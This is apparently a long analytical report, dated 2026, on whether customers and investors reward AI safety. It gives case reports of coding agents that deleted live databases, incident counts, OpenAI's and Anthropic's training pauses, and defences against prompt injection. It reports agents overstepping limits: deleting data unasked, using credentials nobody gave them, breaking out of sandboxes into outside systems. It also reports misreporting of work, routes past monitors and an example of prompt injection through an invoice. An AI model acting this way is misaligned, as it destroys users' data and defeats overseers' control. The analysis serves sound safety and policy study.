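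These experiments have some of the same weaknesses as the business surveys. Participants rated models after short conversations and did not pay for them, and people might well prefer a tactful, honest chatbot to either type that Rathje and colleagues compared. Flattery may also sell less well in programming, where a failed test quickly shows that code the model called excellent does not work. Flattery is most dangerous when a person asks for advice and nothing outside the conversation can show that the advice was bad.

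### What buyers can judge, and when

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase from those they discover through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added in 1973 that some qualities stay hidden even after use, such as whether a car needed the repair a mechanic recommended.

Before buying an agent, a firm can check which actions need approval, which files and services the agent can access, and whether it keeps a record of what it did. From these checks, the firm can learn that a control exists, but not how well it works. For example, Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands that permission prompts showed them, though such prompts look like a strong safeguard on a feature list.

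A firm that uses an agent learns how often it breaks software, takes actions nobody asked for or needs a person to step in. The firm learns much less about rare failures. Suppose one agent causes a disaster once in every 100,000 tasks on average and another once in every million. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster with the first and a 99% chance with the second, so it can rarely tell from its own experience which is safer. A supplier with thousands of customers, or an insurer, could measure the difference if customers report failures.

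Ordinary use will probably never show a buyer how a model would behave if it believed nobody was watching. It probably won't reveal subtle flattery either, unless the buyer can independently check the answers.

A buyer can also lose the ability to judge a quality of what it buys. The company that He and colleagues studied could once learn about its agents' code from human reviewers who read it and commented. By April 2026, those reviewers left written comments on only about a fifth of the company's pull requests, so more of what it knew about its code came from other AI systems.

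## Case reports: agents that destroyed their users' data

A firm notices when an agent deletes its database, even if it has trouble judging the code its agents write. If bad experiences lead customers to pay for any kind of safety, that should include protection against data loss. A few public cases are detailed enough to show who bore the loss and what changed afterwards.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, had been using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account about 30 hours later:

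1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using.
3. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
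5. It sent Railway a single deletion command, which Railway's system obeyed at once without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume contained the live database and its backups, so PocketOS lost access to both.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

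On 27 April, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered the data. By then, PocketOS and its customers had spent days on emergency work, and Railway had paid for the recovery. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Crane had contacted lawyers.

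### The agent's error and the infrastructure's

Accounts of the incident differ on several points, including how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover its data from recent months. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. Railway's account is probably right, because Techzine's matches the situation before the recovery.

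Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such instruction. This matters because misunderstanding a request to delete things is a smaller error than deciding to delete something without being asked.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives its holder full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but admits that Railway's interface did not make this option obvious. Those tokens are limited in where they work, but Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do.

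Still, the accounts agree on enough to separate the agent's errors from Railway's. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and didn't ask before deleting the volume. Railway's system accepted an overly broad token, deleted the volume immediately, and kept the ordinary backups with the data. A legal commentary on Mondaq blames weak controls, not the AI. That fairly explains why the loss was so large, but it doesn't excuse the agent's decision to delete the volume.

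When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This so-called confession fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Railway's customers had run into the same weakness before. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer describes deleting the wrong volume on 13 April through the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's website. PocketOS lost its data eleven days later, and Railway closed the gap after that loss had become international news. Customers whose losses get less publicity may wait longer for a fix.

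### Replit and a lost project

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. It then misreported what it had done and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

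Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and promised Lemkin a refund. He said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin lost time and, briefly, his data, and Replit paid for the refund and the repairs.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) later tested whether separating the databases addresses the cause. They built a small offline copy of the situation, in which an agent had to fix a bug and the project's tests used the live database. A second copy differed only in using a temporary database for the tests. Current models wiped live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the separate one.

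The repair therefore works, at least in this reconstruction. But more than a year after Replit's accident, current models still made a similar mistake about half the time when no external safeguard prevented it. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, so they could not reproduce every detail of the accident.

In a September 2026 case that ended less well, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere.

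The agent wrote a script to clear the old test folder. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script protected the top-level junctions but not the folders nested below them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of which were live. It also destroyed the project's local version history, which the developer would have needed to restore the live files.

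The developer lost the work. He admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, so he had no remote copy. As far as the reports show, nobody compensated him and Anthropic made no changes. This case is less certain than the other two because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

### Counting the cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the best-known attempt to count such incidents. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

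The report is inconsistent about what these numbers cover. It describes the 188 cases in one place as direct harm to an organisation without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved companies' live systems. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 and match neither total. One of its examples, a leak of Sears customer records, seems to have come from a badly configured database rather than an agent's actions.

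Cyera also has a commercial interest in a high count of accidents, because *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes the launch of its product Agent Guardian. This is a reason to compare the count with others, though it does not make the count wrong.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked them all. Its authors work at Anaconda, a software company, so this is not a disinterested academic count either. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources they could find.

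| Collection | Period | What it contains | Cases without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | September 2023 to May 2026 | 344 cases relevant to businesses | 188 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to September 2026 | 487 records, including attacks and demonstrations | 92, of which 87 caused real harm |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | 253 reported incidents, 72 with real-world harm | 62 of the 72 |

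The collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases more than once. Their definitions also differ, which probably explains much of the gap between 188 and 87. But all three contain dozens of cases in which an agent did damage without an attacker, so PocketOS was not an isolated case.

None of the collections shows how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely. Firms may also keep embarrassing accidents quiet. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise. Agents could have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and journalists had become more interested in their mistakes.

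Press reports can also blame agents for human errors. Tom's Hardware ran one dramatic headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Wang and colleagues describe a similar story about a Swedish television show, in which the broadcaster investigated and blamed people. Of the 253 incident records they checked, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, date or model name.

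### Which repairs arrived quickly

After an accident, a company can limit what the agent can do or make its actions easier to reverse, both without changing the model, or it can try to improve the agent's judgment.

| Repair | Example | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Railway delays deletions by 48 hours | Within days of the PocketOS case |
| Separated data and backups | Replit separates live data from development data | Rollout began within days |
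| Confirmation steps | Prisma's database tool requires human consent for the most destructive commands | Already on sale |
| Narrower permissions | Railway plans to make token choices clearer | Still unfinished after the accident |
| Better judgment in the model | Training an agent to check before it deletes | No public change tied to these cases |

Railway could add its deletion delay quickly because it already had one for deletions made through its website. Those deletions waited 48 hours, during which an administrator could cancel them, according to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. After the accident, Railway applied the same delay to commands sent by software and also delayed the deletion of backups, without requiring customers to change anything.

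Even this simple repair causes problems. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a customer who mistook the delay for a fault and kept repeating commands that had already worked. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer could not redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit. These problems are minor compared with losing a database.

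Separate backups are also cheap, yet many users don't keep them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss. In July 2026, SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data.

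Confirmation steps are easy to add to a tool, but they depend on people paying attention. Prisma's database software now refuses to run its most destructive commands for any agent it detects until a human explicitly agrees. In tests by Wang and colleagues, user confirmation prevented all harm. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggested that real users may do worse.

Narrower permissions take longer because the supplier has to redesign its tokens and each customer has to choose the right one. Crane claims that Railway's users had been asking for narrower permissions for years. After the accident, Abdelwahab promised only to review how customers choose a token's level of access. Railway offers agents a safer connection, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but it cannot force an agent to use that connection if the agent can read a file containing a broader token.

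Developers may have changed their models in response to these accidents without announcing it, since they train new models all the time and rarely explain which accident prompted which change. But the problem was still common when Wang and colleagues replicated many kinds of incident. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard.

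### Do these accidents pay for alignment?

Accidents like the one at PocketOS meet all four of the earlier conditions for finding a paying customer, which suggests but does not prove that customers will pay developers to make agents better behaved.

Crane's demands suggest otherwise. He asked for confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored separately from the original data, and published promises about data recovery. His fifth demand was that safety not depend only on a model's written instructions. He did not ask for a model with better judgment, although he planned to write separately about the model's responsibility. He said he was already using the best model on sale.

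Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these accidents are failures of tools, not of agents, and that tools should make catastrophic actions impossible to start. Prisma sells such tools, but the argument has merit because a deletion delay protects customers from their own mistakes as well as those of any model.

Limits outside the model, such as a delay before deletions take effect, can also reduce what a customer will pay for a model with better judgment. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of making a deletion that costs the customer $100,000 (these figures are invented). The expected loss is $100 a month, so a model that halves the risk is worth an extra $50 a month. If a deletion delay makes 95% of these losses recoverable at no cost, the expected loss falls to $5 a month, and the better model is worth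 only an extra $2.50.

Outside limits on an agent, such as requiring human approval for some actions, become more disruptive as the agent works for longer without supervision. Suppose each action has an independent 2% chance of needing approval. An agent then has an 82% chance of finishing a 10-action task without interruption, but less than a 2% chance of finishing a 200-action task without one. An agent working overnight may stop for approval an hour after its owner goes to bed. The owner can loosen the limits, pay somebody to watch the agent, or buy one that rarely needs to be stopped.

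Many experienced Claude Code users already approve everything automatically. This leaves more decisions to the agent, so its judgment should be worth more to them.

Better judgment also helps in situations that no supplier has prepared for. Railway's delay protects data at Railway, but an agent may use dozens of other services, some with no way to undo a deletion. An agent that checks before it deletes is safer on all of them. The more services an agent can use, the harder it is to restrict every dangerous action.

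This reply is strong for confirmation steps but weaker for reversible actions. A deletion delay doesn't interrupt an agent, even on long tasks, so customers can keep it when they remove confirmation prompts. But it can't help with an email that has reached the wrong person or a payment the recipient won't return. We should therefore expect the most demand for good judgment where agents often take irreversible actions.

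It is less clear how much of this judgment counts as alignment. Wang and colleagues found that in the 62 harmful incidents without an attacker, agents did the assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an equally long note that did not mention the hazard, harm still occurred in 83% to 98% of runs, and repeating a rule also failed to prevent most of the harm.

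These results suggest that the models often did not recognize the danger, but avoided it once someone pointed it out. Customers would pay for an agent that notices when a test uses the live database or a Windows folder points to another location. Teaching an agent to notice such things is largely capability work, even though it prevents accidents.

The PocketOS agent also searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task and used it to get around an obstacle. Agents have exceeded their permitted limits in laboratory tests as well. Restraint in such situations is much closer to alignment. A customer who only counts deleted databases cannot easily tell whether a developer has taught its agent restraint or just how to recognise databases.

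## Case reports: what happened when AI companies held back

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents with their own agents, and both slowed some of their work afterwards. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and lost government business over it. These decisions are natural experiments, meaning researchers can study them somewhat like experiments although nobody arranged them that way. A company that holds back should lose customers or investors if the market punishes caution, and gain them if the market rewards it.

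### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI did not seem to know its agents had been working together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the most serious of its kind known to the company, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*.

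Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) implies sales of $15 million about every three hours. The estimate excludes staff time and any spending by Hugging Face and the other victims.

As a precaution, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development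 for safety reasons.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Delay could easily account for most of the total. If a model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year (an invented figure), releasing it two weeks late would lose the developer about $380 million in sales. However, a pause in training need not delay a product. OpenAI kept working on its commercial products and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

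Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. If the monitors flag something worrying, staff should stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI has given inconsistent reasons for its pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had early evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini reports that the policy required a pause at that level. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to honour its commitment to slow down when risks became unacceptable. The incident and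 the evidence about Astra probably both contributed, so it is hard to isolate the incident's effect even on the pause itself.

### The second pause and the shelved model

In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October after cutting off their internet access.

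During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the flaw and that Brotli released updated versions. OpenAI had done the work to protect itself, but other Brotli users also benefited for free.

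OpenAI also concluded that agents had no trivial route to the internet that would hide their activity from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That is a fairly narrow assurance. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found a way for agents to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

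Just before training resumed, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company explained that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Customers would notice both faults. An agent that exceeds its authorisation may delete a database, and if an agent misreports its work, the customer has to recheck it. Shelving the model may therefore have been as much ordinary quality control as a sacrifice for safety.

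Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, roughly two to seven weeks after the shelved model was due. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better professional work at lower cost and discusses safety and alignment near the end. That order suggests OpenAI thinks its customers are mainly buying better, less expensive professional work.

The delay did not clearly fix the reporting fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 had similar alignment results to GPT-6 Astra but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI compared it with the model already on sale, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than the one OpenAI shelved.

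OpenAI fixed at least one fault that customers were unlikely to notice. SecureBio, which tests models for their potential to help with biological weapons, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when testers switched off the separate classifiers around it. With all its safeguards on, the system refused every time. OpenAI still supplied a new version, and the model itself then refused every request on the test. OpenAI's safety policy, its reputation and the prospect of a published report are more likely explanations for this fix than ordinary sales pressure.

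### Anthropic's pauses and its change of policy

Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported halting external evaluations of hacking ability and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also reassigned roughly 150 engineers. Its revenue still rose sharply in the third quarter, which included those weeks.

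In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. The version of 24 February separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to doing the latter alone.

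Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a competitive reason for changing the company's promise. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the race models too, a firm achieves much less by slowing down alone. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because it anticipated competitive pressure, so the change is not evidence that a pause had already hurt it in the market.

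The two lists differ greatly on automated AI research. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI dramatically accelerates research should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards and published risk reports. A company could take all these substantial measures and still be unable to make the recommended argument. In November Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold of dramatically accelerated research, so the difference now affects a company with a product to sell.

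The August pauses do not refute the competitive argument. They lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and the two companies paused at about the same time. A company might accept a short, partial pause but still refuse to stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon, officially the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* traces the dispute to Anthropic's objection to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

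Hegseth had announced the decision on 27 February, three days after Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect. That week, Anthropic dropped one restraint for competitive reasons and lost a very large customer for keeping another. A long pause could have put Anthropic behind in every market, while refusing to allow two uses put only its government business directly at risk.

The punishment affects more than the Pentagon's own purchases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that businesses relying on Claude for government work may breach their contracts or have their service disrupted. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

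Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled one of them unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The second law required only a reasonable concern about national security, not bad intent by Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this concern reasonable, although Anthropic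 had since resolved the refusals at the agency.

The Pentagon sees a refusal as a reliability failure. Most businesses never ask a model to do anything its developer forbids, so they rarely have to choose between reliability and restraint. A customer that wants a forbidden use will pay for fewer restrictions, and if that customer is a government, it can also use the law to punish the supplier.

*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling discourages AI developers from adopting safeguards. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The dispute was therefore still open when Anthropic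 listed its shares the next day.

Anthropic's run rate rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so losing government work did not stop its growth, though it might have grown faster otherwise. The refusal may also have won it some support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, and goodwill among employees like these could help Anthropic compete for scarce researchers.

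### Revenue and valuation afterwards

OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing through its pauses, but reports conflict on how much. The August figure was just over $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion, while The Paypers later relayed a figure of $50 billion. Growth since August was about three-quarters by the Axios figure and about a quarter by the Paypers figure.

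Neither rate is much evidence of how customers react to pauses, because the pauses stopped training and research while customers went on using models that OpenAI had already finished. The pauses would affect customers only later, if the next model arrived late or was worse than a rival's.

OpenAI's valuation is also mixed evidence. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March. In late September, just after news of the shelved model, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November the figure was $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had put off its stock-market listing until 2027. The drop of about 11% could reflect concern over the incidents, but the two figures may not count new investment in the same way. Investors had also become more sceptical of the whole industry, which the Korea Times attributes to the enormous cost and debt of building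 AI infrastructure.

Investors in Anthropic's IPO knew about the company's pauses, its dispute with the Pentagon and its warning that AI could pose existential risks, but they still paid more than the initial range of $70 to $78 a share. The IPO was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17% higher, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic's caution evidently did not stop investors from buying its shares. Whether it raised or lowered the price is unknown, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for a less cautious Anthropic.

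Each case also has other possible explanations for whatever happened next:

| Restraint | Duration | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | GPT-6 Astra went on sale shortly afterwards |
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days | Customers were still adopting GPT-6 Astra |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, with a successor in under two months | Investors were cooling on AI |
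| Anthropic's paused training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI had recently paused as well |
| Anthropic's refusal of two military uses | Since February 2026 | Demand for coding agents was growing very fast |

Five cases at two companies are too few for these influences to average out. OpenAI would best be compared with a close rival that did not pause, but its closest rival paused too. The companies also chose when and how long to hold back, and they may have done so only when it would hurt them little. That would make holding back look less harmful to a company than it usually is.

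Sales records for individual customers would make a better test. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If some of them are customers, OpenAI could compare their later spending with that of similar, unaffected customers. It has an obvious interest in the result, but would have reason not to publish it if it showed that affected customers spent less.

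### Has commercial demand for safety settled at a higher level?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that AI companies' spending on safety will settle at a higher level after the Hugging Face incident. On this view, a company spends on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in lost business, and companies learned from the incident that they had been underestimating those losses. If that is right, donors who fund the same kind of work will mostly save the companies money, and should instead fund research or policy work that no company would buy.

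The first half of the argument is plausible. Since July, OpenAI has isolated its research systems more strictly and accepted the added cost of monitoring, and Anthropic has reassigned engineers. In October, Anthropic also agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. These measures take money and staff time, and OpenAI paused a second time, so its response went beyond a single announcement.

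It is less clear that customers caused any of it. The companies were protecting their own research systems, and OpenAI's policy would have required action over Astra even without the intrusion. Government investigations, covered in a later section, gave both companies another reason to act. These pressures may be strong, but if they account for most of the spending, then it depends on politics and company policy as well as on sales.

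It is also unclear whether spending has settled. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of an incident that would cost the company $1 billion (these figures are invented). If managers put the chance of an incident without them at 10% a year, the safeguards save an expected $50 million and are not worth buying. After an incident, managers might raise their estimate to 60%, which increases the expected saving to $300 million. If a few years without an incident then lower the estimate to 30%, the expected saving falls to $150 million and the company has a reason to cut the safeguards, even if they were what prevented incidents.

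The companies have not yet gone through a long period without an accident. The September escape came about two months after the July intrusion, and The Insider reports that OpenAI expects it may have to pause again. If spending stays high while accidents keep happening, that could be a new equilibrium or a reaction to each accident.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gives some reason for doubt. They had been pressing the company to let outsiders inspect its systems and to keep its models' reasoning readable. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's statement that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

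Current models write out their reasoning, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before writing each piece of this reasoning. The change seems to make models more capable, but it may leave less for monitors to read. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

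Competition also limits what outsiders can check. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes the internal design of OpenAI's models as one of its most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model designs because the company considers them especially likely to leak. Both companies are letting outsiders inspect more of their safety work, but not the model designs, which help determine whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning.

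## Market transactions: defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back mainly because of what the models did on their own. Businesses that use agents also worry about attacks by outsiders, and they are used to paying for protection from hackers. Since 2025, security companies have agreed to pay roughly $2 billion for seven start-ups that protect AI systems, if press reports of the undisclosed prices are right. Whether any of this money helps with alignment depends on what the products do and who wants them.

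### Two attacks with different payers

Suppose a firm's agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. An attacker sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the agent forwards the firm's customer list to the attacker. This is prompt injection. The people on the list may suffer too, but the firm is the main victim because it has lost its data and has to deal with the breach. It therefore has a reason to pay for protection even if no law requires it.

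In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the victims are mostly strangers. Other customers gain little from jailbreak defences and are worse off whenever one blocks a harmless request. The developer therefore usually has to pay for these defences itself, because of its own policy, its reputation or pressure from a government.

That pressure can be expensive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government restricted access to it soon afterwards because of a jailbreak related to hacking, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Few paying customers would have complained about the jailbreak, but the restrictions cost Anthropic more than two weeks of normal sales of its newest model.

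Governments also do some of the testing. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 to improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them prototype safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards. Anthropic has given British and American government researchers similar access.

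Some businesses buy protection against jailbreaks, such as a travel agency that fears its chatbot will embarrass it, but that fear gives them little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from helping people build weapons.

### What the products do

Enterprise security companies usually negotiate prices privately, so the price of a whole company is often easier to find than the price of its product. How the products work is better documented than their prices.

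Some classifiers screen the user's request, or a web page that an agent has fetched, before the model reads it. Others screen the model's answer before anyone receives it. Both kinds use computing power and sometimes block harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which is a lot for a feature that few customers asked for, and refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version added about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of harmless traffic.

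Small refusal rates matter more for agents than for chatbots. If a classifier checks each of 200 steps and has an independent 0.38% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the agent has a 53% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.05%, the chance is about 10%. Agents may trigger false alarms at a different rate from the traffic Anthropic measured, but a customer who wants to leave an agent running overnight would clearly prefer the newer version.

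Other products monitor the connection between an agent and its tools. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes one that intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool, scores the risk, then allows the request, blocks it or removes sensitive data from it. A firewall from the start-up AIR Security looks for problems such as malicious instructions and excessive permissions in the plugins and other add-ons that an agent might use (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

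A stricter approach is to limit what outside text can make an agent do, so that security doesn't depend on recognising attacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which a model plans the task from the user's request alone. An untrusted invoice can supply the amount to pay, but it cannot add a step that emails the customer list. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed.

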